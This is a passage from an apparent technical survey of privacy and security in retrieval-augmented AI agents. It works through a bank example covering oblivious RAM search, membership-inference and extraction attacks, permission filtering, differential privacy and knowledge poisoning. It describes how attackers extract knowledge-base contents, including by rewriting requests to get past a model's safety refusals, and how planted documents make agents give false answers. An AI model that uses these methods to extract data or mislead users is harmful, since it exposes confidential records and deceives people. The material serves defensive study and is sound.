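The simplest arrangement is to keep the whole index in the TEE's protected memory, so that searches never read from the disk. A bank with a million passages could probably afford this, but memory gets expensive for larger collections. *ONYX* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 20 million vectors of 3 kilobytes each, which need 64 gigabytes of memory and cost about $77 a month at the Google Cloud prices it uses. A disk-based index can manage with 4 gigabytes of memory and one unit of disk space, for about $12 a month. But the disk belongs to the host, which can record every read.

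Many vector indexes are graphs in which each passage is a node linked to a few passages with similar embeddings. A search begins at a fixed entry point, moves to the linked passage closest to the query, and repeats until no linked passage is closer than the current one. Suppose the bank's index has seven passages, each stored in its own encrypted disk block, and each embedding has only two numbers.

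| Block | Passage | Embedding | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff handbook (entry point) | (5, 5) | B, D, F |
| B | Supplier list | (2, 6) | A, C |
| C | Payment to Tarn Freight | (1, 8) | B |
| D | Register of outside interests | (8, 6) | A, E |
| E | Employee 114's holding in Tarn Freight | (9, 8) | D |
| F | Office notices | (5, 2) | A, G |
| G | Leeds office closure | (6, 0) | F |

The agent searches for payments to Tarn Freight, and the query's embedding is (1, 7). The program reads block A and compares the squared distances from the query to the three blocks it links to, which are 2 for B, 50 for D and 41 for F. It reads B next because B is closest. B links to C, which is at a squared distance of 1, so the program reads C. C links only back to B, which is further from the query, so the search ends.

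The host has seen the search read encrypted blocks A, B and C. If another officer rephrases the question and its embedding is (2, 8), the search reads the same blocks. A search for employee 114's outside interests, at (9, 7), reads A, D and E. The host can't decrypt any of these blocks, but it can tell that the first two questions were about the same subject and the third was not. When an agent reads A, B and C and then A, D and E within a second, the host also learns that the two subjects are connected.

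The host needs some outside knowledge to attach a meaning to each pattern. According to Rathee and colleagues, one published attack recovers about 85 percent of queries if the attacker already knows roughly ten of them. Other attacks start from a public collection that resembles the private one. An attacker can also plant documents, for example by sending invoices to the bank. Each planted document either appears in a search's results or does not, so an attacker with ten well-chosen documents can in principle distinguish 1,024 subjects. Most of these attacks target keyword search. Rathee and colleagues cite a newer attack on graph indexes like this one, which infers the individual vectors a search used from the disk pages the search read.

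### How oblivious RAM hides a read

A program is oblivious if its access pattern does not depend on its secret inputs. For any two queries, the sequences of reads must have almost identical probability distributions, so that the host learns nothing useful about a query by watching its reads. The bank could achieve this by reading the entire index for every search, but that would be far too slow. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) gives the same protection with far fewer reads by moving each block after every use.

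The version that Onyx builds on stores the blocks in a tree. Each node is a bucket that holds several encrypted blocks, some real and some dummies. Every real block has a randomly chosen leaf and sits somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. Suppose the tree has four leaves and the program needs block C.

1. The program looks up C in a private table called the position map and finds that C's leaf is number 3.
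2. It reads one block from each bucket on the path from the root to leaf 3. One of these blocks is C and the rest are dummies, which look the same to the host.
3. It picks a new random leaf for C, say number 1, and keeps C in a small private buffer called the stash.
4. After a set number of reads, it rewrites one path of the tree, taking the paths in a fixed order. It moves blocks from the stash into buckets where they are allowed to go, adds new dummies and encrypts everything again.

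If C is still in the stash the next time, the program reads a random path anyway. The host therefore sees an unrelated random path for each read, even when the agent asks the same question twice:

| Search | Blocks the program needs | Paths the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Tarn Freight | A, B, C | 2, 4, 3 |
| The same search again | A, B, C | 1, 1, 4 |
| Employee 114's interests | A, D, E | 3, 2, 2 |

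ORAM hides which blocks a search reads but not how many, so the host could tell a search that took three reads from one that took six. To prevent this, an oblivious search always takes the same number of steps and fills any spare ones with dummy reads. The host can still count the searches and see when they happen.

The number of disk reads needed to fetch one block depends on the height of the tree. With 20 million blocks, a binary tree has about 24 levels. Fetching one block then takes about 61 disk reads in Ring ORAM, a standard design, according to a formula from Rathee and colleagues. Their own design needs about eight.

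### Four systems for oblivious search

Compass, published in 2025, keeps the encrypted index on a remote server and runs the search on the user's own computer, which holds the position map and the stash. It doesn't need a TEE. The drawback is that each search takes several network round trips. Rathee and colleagues put Compass at more than a second per search on an index of 10 million vectors, and about 100 searches per dollar.

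**Onyx** moves the searching program into a TEE next to the disk. Running Compass there works poorly because its design reduces network trips by reading a lot of data. Onyx uses a tree that branches in eight, which has about a third as many levels as a binary tree. To read less per step, it fetches only compressed vectors while moving through the graph, then fetches the full vectors for a short list of the best candidates. On the index of 20 million vectors, one virtual processor handled about 70 searches per second at 12 milliseconds each. That comes to more than 8 million searches per dollar, provided the server is busy all month.

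Rathee and colleagues assume that the host cannot see which memory locations the program accesses inside the TEE. That is a large assumption, because TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts from this kind of information. Onyx keeps its position map and a compressed copy of every vector in memory, and the query determines which entries it looks up.

**O2N2** (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. It is designed for double obliviousness, which means that neither the reads from outside storage nor those inside the TEE depend on the query. The position map is the difficult part. It is usually stored in a series of smaller ORAMs, which multiplies the work required for every read.

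O2N2 avoids this by replacing the graph with a set of search trees. At each branch, the program compares one number from the query with a threshold and goes left or right, without backtracking. Each branch stores the current ORAM positions of the two nodes below it, so the program does not need a position map. At the bottom, it reads a whole group of vectors, computes the query's distance to each one, and picks the closest with a fixed sequence of comparisons. A single tree often misses good matches just across a threshold, so the system searches dozens of trees, each built on a differently rotated copy of the data, and combines the results.

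This is very fast for vectors with few numbers, but text embeddings need many more trees. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million text passages with 768 numbers per vector, O2N2 needed 184 trees and 2,540 gigabytes of storage to find 80 percent of the ten nearest passages. Keeping all of that in memory would cost about $3,000 a month at the price Rathee and colleagues use.

**ObliSC**, presented in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving High-Dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Xu, Li and Wang, 2026), solves a narrower problem in which the service provider already knows the documents and only the question is secret. The paper's example is a customer who searches a publisher's technical manuals with text from an unpublished incident report. Even the choice of manual could reveal which product failed.

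ObliSC splits each vector into parts and sorts the collection into groups by each part separately. It pads the groups to equal size, so reading one looks like reading any other. The paper's small example has eight vectors, each split into two halves. The first half of the query matches a group containing vectors 1 and 2 plus one dummy, and the second half matches a group containing vectors 1, 3 and 4. Vector 1 gets two votes, and vectors 2, 3 and 4 get one each. The program then computes full squared distances for these four vectors, which are 1, 65, 52 and 66, and returns vectors 1 and 3 as the two nearest. The numbers of groups, votes and distance calculations are the same for every query. Like O2N2, ObliSC also hides accesses inside the TEE.

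In the next table, recall is the share of the true nearest vectors that a search finds. It covers the nearest ten vectors for the first three systems and the nearest 50 for ObliSC.

| System | What it hides | From whom | 1 million vectors | 9 to 10 million vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Query, index and storage reads | The storage server | At least 90% recall, 40 ms | At least 90%, 470 ms |
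| Onyx | Query, index and disk reads | A host that watches the disk | About 90%, 19 ms | About 90%, 67 ms |
| O2N2 | Query, index, storage and memory reads | A host that watches storage and memory | 90%, 1.3 ms | 85%, 56 ms |
| ObliSC | Query, storage and memory reads | A host that already knows the documents | 96%, 7.5 ms | 96%, 32 ms |

These times come from very different machines. Onyx had one virtual processor, while O2N2 used 32 threads on a machine with 192 virtual processors and 3 terabytes of memory. The Compass figures assume a fast network with a delay of one millisecond. ObliSC was tested on image data, whose vectors contain fewer numbers than those of the text passages used for the other three systems in the last column. The table therefore can't show which system is fastest on equal hardware.

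All of the systems are fast enough for an agent that waits several seconds for its language model. O2N2 was 16 times slower than a standard unprotected search library on a million vectors, but this added only about 1.2 milliseconds. For the bank, the choice depends more on memory costs and on whether it expects the host to attempt something like TDXRay than on speed. Onyx is much cheaper for a large text collection, but O2N2 gives the stronger guarantee. ObliSC would suit searching published regulations but not staff records.

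### Cheaper dummy reads for agent memory

*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) is a design for storing the long-term memory of several agents inside TEEs. It hides searches in a simpler way. For each query, the program reads the group of vectors it needs together with $k-1$ dummy groups, then discards the dummies inside the TEE. With $k = 2$, this doubles the computation and halves the number of searches the system can handle.

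Zhou and colleagues say this avoids the "exponential overhead" of full ORAM. "Exponential" is an overstatement, since the overhead of a tree-based ORAM read grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks. They call their protection "best-effort" and do not measure how much an observer could still learn.

A repeated search shows the weakness. Suppose the memory has 1,000 groups and $k = 4$. An agent looks up the same customer's preferences twice, and the host sees these reads:

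- First search: groups 17, 204, 630 and 881
- Second search: groups 17, 55, 392 and 760

Group 17 is almost certainly the real one. If the program picks its dummies at random, there is about a 99 percent chance that none of them appears in both searches. The program could use the same three dummies for group 17 every time, but then the set of four would identify the search. ORAM doesn't have this problem because it moves each block after reading it. Agents often look up the same preferences and project details, so repeated searches are probably common.

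Dummy reads help against an observer who sees only one search and would have to guess among four groups. MemTrust hides deletions more thoroughly. Removing a forgotten memory from the disk would show the host when the agent forgets something, so the system periodically rewrites the whole database, encrypting live entries with a new key and forgotten ones with a throwaway key. This takes about 12 percent of the processor's time.

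### Searching without trusted hardware

O2N2 and ObliSC still rely on the TEE to keep its memory secret. Li, Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks like TEE.fail, which steal the processor's keys. Cryptographic retrieval avoids this dependence because the cloud provider never holds a key that can decrypt the data.

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption to search encrypted documents with an encrypted query. The bank's own computer encrypts both and keeps the key. The cloud server computes inner products on the ciphertexts and searches an encrypted graph index. Finding the best match is harder than computing the scores, because this kind of encryption supports addition and multiplication but not comparison. PRAG therefore has two modes. In the first, the server replaces comparisons with a polynomial that approximates them. In the second, the bank's computer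 helps with the comparisons, which takes longer.

Both modes must also tolerate small errors, since the encryption scheme works with approximate numbers. If two passages score 0.641 and 0.640, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order. Li, Xu and colleagues estimate how these errors build up over a search and choose encryption settings that keep them smaller than the typical gap between scores. They also add a separate defence against attackers who try to reconstruct the graph from the server's accesses, because encrypting the numbers does not by itself hide a path through the graph.

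On 100,000 samples, the first mode took just under 1.29 seconds per search with 72.45 percent recall. The second took about 7.9 seconds with 74.45 percent recall. O2N2 searched ten times as many vectors in about a thousandth of the first mode's time and found 90 percent of the nearest ten. This gap is too large for differences in data and machines to explain. Other cryptographic systems are similarly slow. Li, Guo and colleagues cite 1.49 seconds for Panther on a million vectors. In Xu, Li and Wang's tests, PACMANN, which protects only the query, took 1.1 seconds on a million vectors and 1.7 seconds on 100 million.

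Li, Xu and colleagues also assume that PRAG's server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn the bank's secrets. The design therefore protects those secrets but does not guarantee correct results. Onyx checks data from the disk for tampering but relies on a separate mechanism to detect old copies.

Client-side search, as in Compass, needs no trusted hardware and is much faster than PRAG when the user is close to the server. BiSON, a newer system of this kind, took 22 to 52 milliseconds per search when Xu, Li and Wang ran it locally, but 0.6 to 1.2 seconds over a simulated long-distance network. The bank would also need a trusted computer with several hundred megabytes of free memory to run the search.

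An agent that searches ten times for one answer would spend about 13 seconds on retrieval with PRAG's faster mode. The bank might accept that for its most sensitive files. But the language model still needs the retrieved passages in plaintext, so the bank would have to run the model on its own machines or go back to trusting a TEE.

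## What users can extract by asking questions

Encryption, attestation and oblivious search protect the bank's records from outsiders and the host operator, but not from people the bank allows to ask questions. Suppose the bank opens its agent to all staff, although most of them are not allowed to read the compliance files. The model reads the retrieved passages inside the TEE and writes an answer, which then leaves the TEE for the employee's computer. The system is meant to deliver answers this way, so the hardware has worked correctly even if the answer contains something the employee should not know.

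An employee could misuse this access in two ways, neither of which requires stolen vectors or planted instructions. In membership inference, the employee checks whether the knowledge base contains a document they already have. In content extraction, they try to obtain text they have never seen. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, point out that membership inference can reveal only facts about documents the attacker can already name. Extraction has no such limit but is harder, because the attacker must get the search to return unknown documents and the model to repeat them.

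Revealing only that a document is in the knowledge base can be a serious leak. Suppose employee 114 has a copy of a letter in which a former colleague complains about the payments to Tarn Freight. If employee 114 finds out that the compliance department's knowledge base contains that letter, they learn that someone has reported them and that the bank may be investigating.

### Testing for a single document

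A RAG system usually answers detailed questions about a document better when it can retrieve that document. An attacker can use this difference to test whether a document is in the system's database. Early membership tests of this kind were crude. For example, some asked the model whether a sentence appeared in its context, and a filter can easily recognise such questions. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MEntA that uses ordinary-looking questions instead.

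1. A small language model reads the candidate document and writes five questions about details from different parts of it. The attacker puts a short summary of the document before each question, which helps the search find it.
2. The attacker sends the questions and collects the answers.
3. A program splits each answer into separate claims, and a second model judges whether each claim follows from the document.
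4. A question scores 1 if at least one claim follows from the document, and loses 1 if the system replies that it does not know. The attacker averages the scores.

For $n$ questions, the result is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E_i - R_i\right)$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains a supported claim and $R_i$ is 1 if it contains a refusal. If employee 114 gets four supported answers and one refusal, the letter scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. One lucky answer and four refusals would give −0.6. In the tests, documents in the collection mostly scored above zero and the others mostly below.

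Nguyen and colleagues tested MEntA on three public collections of medical and scientific texts, with 1,000 documents inside each knowledge base and 1,000 outside. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random document from inside the knowledge base scores higher than a random one from outside. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Phi-4, the largest of the four models they attacked, with each defence applied separately.

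| Collection | No defence | Noise added to the answer | Passages put in random order | Model told not to copy passages | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.989 | 0.913 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| SCIDOCS | 0.991 | 0.916 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.953 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.893 | 0.836 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.846 |

None of the defences came close to stopping the attack. Noise helped most, but it also damaged the answers. In one example, a clear sentence about caffeine and infertility became a few disconnected words. Switching off retrieval on another model reduced the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.52, which confirms that the signal came from the retrieved documents and not from the summary in the question.

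The tested system had instructions to reply "I don't know" when the passages did not contain the answer. This is good practice because it discourages the model from inventing facts, but it also gives the attacker a clear sign that a document is missing.

The attack works better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a long list. On SCIDOCS, it found about 91 percent of the documents in the collection and wrongly flagged 1 percent of those outside it. If an attacker tested 1,000 documents and only ten were in the collection, the attack would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about ten. Employee 114 has only one letter to test and good reason to think the bank has it. Testing it would cost a small fraction of a cent.

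Detecting the attack questions is also difficult. A language model used as a detector caught only 6 percent of them on two of the collections and 26 percent on the third. Another detector, Mirabel, flags questions that are unusually similar to a single document. It caught between 45 and 99 percent of the attack questions, but also flagged 52 to 88 percent of the innocent ones. The bank would have the same problem, since a compliance officer asking about a particular payment also wants a single document. Nguyen and colleagues suggest monitoring whole sessions instead, and requiring stronger authentication when someone's questions keep retrieving the same document.

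### What the length limit gives away

Many services let a program set the maximum length of an answer. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *BudgetLeak* that this setting provides another membership signal. As the limit increases, the answer comes to resemble a document faster if the system can retrieve it, because the added text can include more of the document's details. Without the document, the added text is mostly general knowledge.

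The attacker takes a record with a known question and answer, such as a patient's question and the doctor's reply. They send the question 14 times, raising the response limit from 10 to 270 tokens in steps of 20. A program measures how closely each response matches the known answer in wording and meaning, and a classifier analyzes how the similarity grows. To train the classifier, the attacker builds their own RAG system from similar data, so they know which records it contains.

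On a collection of medical conversations, this attack classified 98.2 percent of records correctly, compared with at most 76.1 percent for earlier attacks. Guessing would score 50 percent, because half of the test records were in the collection. An attacker who knows nothing about the system can skip the training and sort the records into two groups by their pattern. On the same medical data, that version classified 86 percent correctly with a Llama model, but only 66.5 percent with a Mistral model.

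The trained attack can work with fewer questions. On a collection of web questions, it classified 93.9 percent of records correctly using two length limits, compared with 95.9 percent using all 14. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the two-limit version found only 1.1 percent of the records inside the collection, while the full attack found 11.5 percent.

Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o reword either the question or the response, and the AUC on the medical data stayed above 0.98. Rewording leaves most of the facts in place, and this attack measures how quickly they appear. The bank could instead fix the length limit, which would remove the attacker's most precise control. An employee could still ask for "ten words" or "a full page", but the model would follow such requests less exactly. MEntA would still work because it needs only the final answers.

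### Copying out the knowledge base

An extraction query usually combines text that steers the search towards documents the attacker has not seen yet with an instruction for the model to repeat whatever it received. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences under the same conditions, using medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and an encyclopedia of Pokémon.

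The attacks differ mainly in how they steer the search. DGEA builds strings of tokens whose embeddings are far from everything it has already extracted. CopyBreak alternates between querying new subjects and querying text that might come just before or after a passage it has found. IKEA asks natural questions about the subject and never tells the model to copy anything. The table shows how many different passages each attack reached, as a percentage of all passages the search returned.

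| Attack | No defence | Minimum similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

A minimum similarity score makes the search discard passages that match the query poorly. This works well against DGEA, whose odd strings match real documents poorly, but not against natural questions like IKEA's. IKEA's figure rose, probably because the rule also removed repeated passages from the total. A stricter minimum stopped nearly every attack but also made the search miss many passages that honest users needed. Another weakness of DGEA is that it works well only when the attacker uses the same embedding model as the target system.

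The other three defences act on the question or the answer. A language model that rejects questions asking for copied text blocked most attacks but not IKEA. An instruction telling the model not to reveal private passages also failed to stop IKEA. Asking the model to summarise the passages reduced copying in every attack. On Vietnamese medical data, it cut one attack's word overlap with the passages from 100 to about 4 percent, but on Chinese data only from 61 to 36 percent.

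Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection. How much the remaining leak matters depends on what the owner wants to keep secret. A publisher mainly wants to protect its wording, so revealing only a summary removes most of the harm. The bank wants to protect facts, and a summary could still reveal that employee 114 approved the payment and owns part of the supplier.

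A more capable model can leak more. In this benchmark, GPT-4o and its smaller version copied more than two small open models did, because they were better at following the instruction to copy. Safety training can make a model refuse such instructions, but He and colleagues got past it by using other language models to rewrite the request until it worked. They extracted 35 percent of a knowledge base behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where earlier attacks had extracted nothing. These models are all old by late-2026 standards, so the bank should test its own.

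### Checking permissions before the search

Users can often extract restricted information without an attack. The bank's agent uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. This account can open every file because senior compliance officers need answers from all of them. When a junior employee asks, "What do we know about employee 114?", the agent searches with the service account's permissions, finds the complaint letter and summarises it. The junior employee could not have opened that letter in the bank's document system.

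The bank can prevent this by running each search with the permissions of the person who asked. The retrieval program should get the employee's identity from the login system, not from the model, because a user could prompt the model to supply another person's identity. The program can then filter the results at three points.

| Where the filter acts | What the model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
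| Before the search | Only passages the employee may open | Needs up-to-date permission labels and an index that supports filtering |
| After the search, before the prompt | Only passages the employee may open | May leave few useful passages, or none |
| In the final answer | Everything the search found | Must recognise a secret in any wording |

Filtering after the search is easy to add to an existing system, but it can leave the employee with few or no results. Suppose the employee may open 10 percent of the passages and the search returns the best five from the whole collection. If permissions are unrelated to relevance, all five will be forbidden about 59 percent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The program could fetch 50 passages to end up with five on average, but the number would still vary from question to question. The program must also hide how many passages it removed, because a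 message such as "4 results hidden" would reveal to employee 114 that the bank has restricted files about Tarn Freight.

Filtering before the search avoids both problems, since the program ranks only the passages the employee may open. Filtering a graph index takes some care, however. In the bank's seven-passage example, the only route to the Tarn Freight payment runs through the supplier list. If the employee may read the payment but not the list, deleting the list would make the payment impossible to find. The program can instead pass through forbidden passages without returning them, or keep a separate index for each group of staff.

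A filter on the final answer is useful only as a second check, because the model has already read the secret by then. The filter might remove an account number but miss a leak that consists only of the word "yes", as when a user asks whether employee 114 is under investigation. An agent may also have used the forbidden passage to choose its next search or send a message before writing its answer.

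Copies need the same permissions as their sources. If the agent saves a note about the letter in its long-term memory while working for a senior officer, a junior employee's search could later find the note. The note should therefore carry the restrictions of every document the agent read to write it. The bank also has to update the labels promptly when someone changes jobs.

Xu and colleagues include this kind of access control in the last of their four layers of defence, and cite AC-RAG, a system that enforces detailed permissions on retrieved knowledge. For the bank, filtering before the search is the most important protection in this section, because an employee cannot extract a passage that was excluded from the search, whatever they ask.

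### Limiting the influence of any one record

Permissions don't help when the bank wants people to learn something from files they aren't allowed to read. For example, managers might ask which conflicts of interest are most common in purchasing to plan training. The answer should draw on the confidential cases without exposing any one of them.

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of this goal. Let $D$ be the knowledge base and $D'$ the same knowledge base with one record added or removed. A randomised system $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

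$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any answer. A smaller value gives more privacy. The second number, $\delta$, allows a small exception to the limit and should be close to zero.

This also limits membership inference. If a document is equally likely to be inside or outside the collection and $\delta$ is zero, the inequalities for such tests in *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) imply that an attacker can guess correctly with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

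| ε | Highest possible accuracy of a membership test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The values reported for several published RAG systems are between 5 and 10. At those values the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the actual leak may be much smaller than the limit.

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on what counts as one record. The five systems in Zhang's survey protect single documents, but the bank wants to protect people. If employee 114 appears in a payment record, the register of interests and the complaint letter, a document-level $\varepsilon$ of 2 guarantees the employee only an $\varepsilon$ of 6. Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records, for whom an $\varepsilon$ of 10 becomes 200. The exception $\delta$ can grow even faster. With $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, two documents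 push the combined $\delta$ above 1, and the general formula then guarantees nothing.

### How noise enters the answer

Random changes to the words of an answer would quickly make it unreadable. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add the noise earlier, while choosing a few keywords. Their system, DP-KSA, retrieves 80 documents and has the model answer the question 80 times, using a different document each time. It then counts how many of the answers contain each word. For the managers' question, the counts might look like this:

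| Word | Answers containing it |
|---|---|
| shareholding | 61 |
| supplier | 58 |
| undeclared | 55 |
| Tarn | 3 |
| 114 | 2 |

The system looks for a large gap in the counts, here between 55 and 3, and adds randomness to the choice of where to cut. Replacing one document changes only one answer, so it can change each count by at most one and the gap by at most two. If the gap is larger than two, the same words have the highest counts with or without any one document. The system adds noise to the gap, subtracts a safety margin and checks that the result is above two. If so, it gives the top words and the question to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the documents. If not, the model answers from its general knowledge.

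"Tarn" and "114" stay out of the answer because few documents mention them. For the same reason, the method is useless for the bank's original task of finding who approved the payment to Tarn Freight. That answer depends on a single record, and differential privacy is designed to hide what any single record contains.

Tang and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections, using Wikipedia as the knowledge base. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On the first collection, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.67 without retrieval, 22.55 with protected retrieval at $\varepsilon = 2$, and 25.18 at $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, protected retrieval was generally no better than no retrieval, and sometimes worse. On the second collection, the same model scored 55.12 without retrieval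 and 56.92 with protected retrieval at $\varepsilon = 5$.

With only 100 questions, gains of one or two points could easily be chance. Even without noise, reducing the documents to keywords usually scored below ordinary RAG on the first collection. Results were better in some other cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model at $\varepsilon = 3$ nearly matched ordinary RAG, perhaps because larger models can do more with a few keywords. But every question needs 81 model calls instead of one, which would be expensive on confidential GPUs.

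### Why an agent uses up the budget faster

Each answer reveals a little more about the same records, so the privacy losses add up. In the simplest calculation, $T$ answers with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each have a total loss of $T\varepsilon$. More exact formulas lower this total only slightly at the values of $\varepsilon$ that RAG systems use. Zhang calculates that they can reduce the total for 100 answers from 100 to about 83.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but only from 200 to 199.6 at $\varepsilon = 2$. The total does not reset overnight, because users remember the earlier answers.

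Suppose the bank sets a total budget of 10 and each protected search uses 2. A system that searches once per question can answer five questions. An agent that makes ten searches for one task would need 20, so it would run out halfway through its first task. To fit the task within the budget, the bank would have to limit each search to 1, a level at which DP-KSA was generally no better than no retrieval. The intermediate searches count even if the user sees only the final answer, because each one reads the private records again and influences what the agent does next.

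This addition also shows that the noise in the MEntA tests was weaker than its $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 suggests. If Nguyen and colleagues had applied that setting to each whole answer, the total for five answers would have been 0.5, and with a negligible $\delta$ the AUC could not have exceeded 0.62. The measured AUC was between 0.84 and 0.92. They may have applied the setting to smaller pieces of the answer, such as single tokens, whose losses also add up.

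*Private-RAG* (2025) proposes giving each document its own privacy budget. The system draws on that budget only when the document is relevant to a question, and stops using the document once the budget runs out. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports that this approach can answer 100 questions within a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. However, Zhang notes that in the reported setting, each document can be used for only one relevant question. That suits questions on many different subjects, but an agent often returns to the same few documents, such as the bank's rule on connected companies, and would lose access to them almost immediately. The bank could keep that rule in a separate, unprotected collection because it isn't secret, but the staff records would still become unavailable as their budgets ran out.

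Showing sources also conflicts with differential privacy. A compliance officer wants to see the record behind a claim, but under differential privacy the system can show any identifiable private document with probability at most $\delta$. A system that always displays its sources therefore cannot offer a meaningful privacy guarantee, whatever its $\varepsilon$.

For agents, the most practical version is probably to use the privacy budget once, before anyone asks a question. DP-SynRAG, a system in Zhang's survey, generates an artificial collection that preserves common patterns in the real one. An agent can search this collection any number of times without further privacy loss, as long as it never reads the originals. The reported $\varepsilon$ is 10, so the formal guarantee is weak, and details that appear in only a few documents are lost. The bank could use such a collection to answer managers'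 questions about common conflicts, and let compliance officers search the real files under their own permissions.

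## How poisoned documents change an agent's answers

Permissions control which records an employee can read, but they don't stop anyone from adding a false record that the agent could retrieve. This attack, called knowledge poisoning, differs from planting a hidden instruction because the model uses the planted text as fact rather than as a command to follow.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

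Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out two conditions that a planted passage has to meet. Let $D$ be the knowledge base, $Q$ the question, $p$ the planted passage and $R$ the false answer. Let $E_k(Q; D)$ be the $k$ passages in $D$ that score highest against $Q$. The retrieval condition is that the planted passage is one of the top $k$:

$$p \in E_k(Q;\ D \cup \{p\})$$

To meet it, $p$ only has to outscore the passage that used to rank $k$-th. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer after reading the retrieved passages:

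$$\text{LLM}\left(Q,\ E_k(Q;\ D \cup \{p\})\right) = R$$

When writing their texts, Zou and colleagues used an easier test, in which the model reads only the planted text. A text that passes this test can still fail when the prompt also contains the true record.

Suppose an employee asks the bank's agent when the Leeds office closes. The right answer is 2 May, but a prankster wants the agent to say 16 May. The system retrieves the two highest-scoring passages. Among the genuine passages, the closing notice scores 0.92 and the next best, a note about moving desks, scores 0.70. A planted passage therefore needs to score above 0.70 to be retrieved.

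| Planted passage | Score | In the top two? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds parking rules, with no closing date | 0.78 | Yes | 2 May |
| A canteen menu that mentions a closure on 16 May | 0.41 | No | 2 May |
| A notice giving 16 May as the closing date | 0.88 | Yes | Uncertain |

The parking rules meet the retrieval condition but contain nothing that would change the model's answer. The canteen menu contains the false date but never reaches the model. When the false notice is added, the model receives two notices with different dates and has to choose between them.

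Zou and colleagues found in experiments that an attacker needs texts that the search will retrieve and that will lead the model to the false answer. When they planted bare copies of each question, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the false answer to only 3 percent of the questions. When they planted false passages not tailored to the search, these made up about half of the retrieved texts, and the model gave the false answer to 69 percent of the questions. Texts designed to meet both conditions succeeded on 97 percent.

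### From five planted texts to one

The 97 percent figure comes from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a knowledge base of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions, planted five texts for each, and had the system retrieve five passages. The attack succeeded on 99 percent of the questions from HotpotQA and 91 percent of those from MS MARCO, two other collections.

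The weakness of this test is that the five planted texts can fill all five retrieval slots. On Natural Questions they filled about 96 percent of the slots, so the model rarely received a true passage. The result shows that a model repeats the answer in its retrieved passages when they all agree, but it provides little evidence about what happens when false passages are retrieved alongside true ones.

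In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at 50 of these questions and found that most had fewer than three passages supporting the right answer among the top five. They then allowed the attacker only one planted text per question. PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo on Natural Questions fell from 92 percent with five planted texts to 54 percent with one. The search still returned the planted text for 99 percent of the questions, so nearly all of the drop came from the generation condition. The prompt now included true passages again, and the model often based its answer on them.

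Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, is designed for this situation. Its single text presents the true answer as out of date, which can lead the model to discount the other passages. The attack succeeded on 85 to 97 percent of the Natural Questions items across four OpenAI models. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference. In one version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect answers to related questions.

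An attacker using CorruptRAG has to know the question and its correct answer, but doesn't need to see the knowledge base or know which models the system uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually learn the correct answer by asking the system.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also plants one document per question. Each document describes invented events that made the old answer obsolete. The attack succeeded on 86 to 91 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent from HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent from MS MARCO. It matched or beat the best earlier attack in every test, by up to 11 percentage points.

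These figures come from very small knowledge bases. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 planted ones, so almost half of the collection was false. For HotpotQA, a third of the collection was false. The attack did worst on MS MARCO, which had about 9,100 clean passages, though the questions also differ between datasets, so size may not be the cause. The results don't show how well the attack would work against millions of documents.

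### One planted document against four designs

All of these attacks targeted systems that search once and then answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested whether other designs resist better. The experiment used 921 Natural Questions items, the full Wikipedia collection and the same model, GPT-5-mini, in four systems:

- **Plain RAG** retrieves ten passages and answers in one step.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model search as often as it likes, reword its queries and open single documents.
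- **Debate** gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue for several rounds, and another copy writes the answer.
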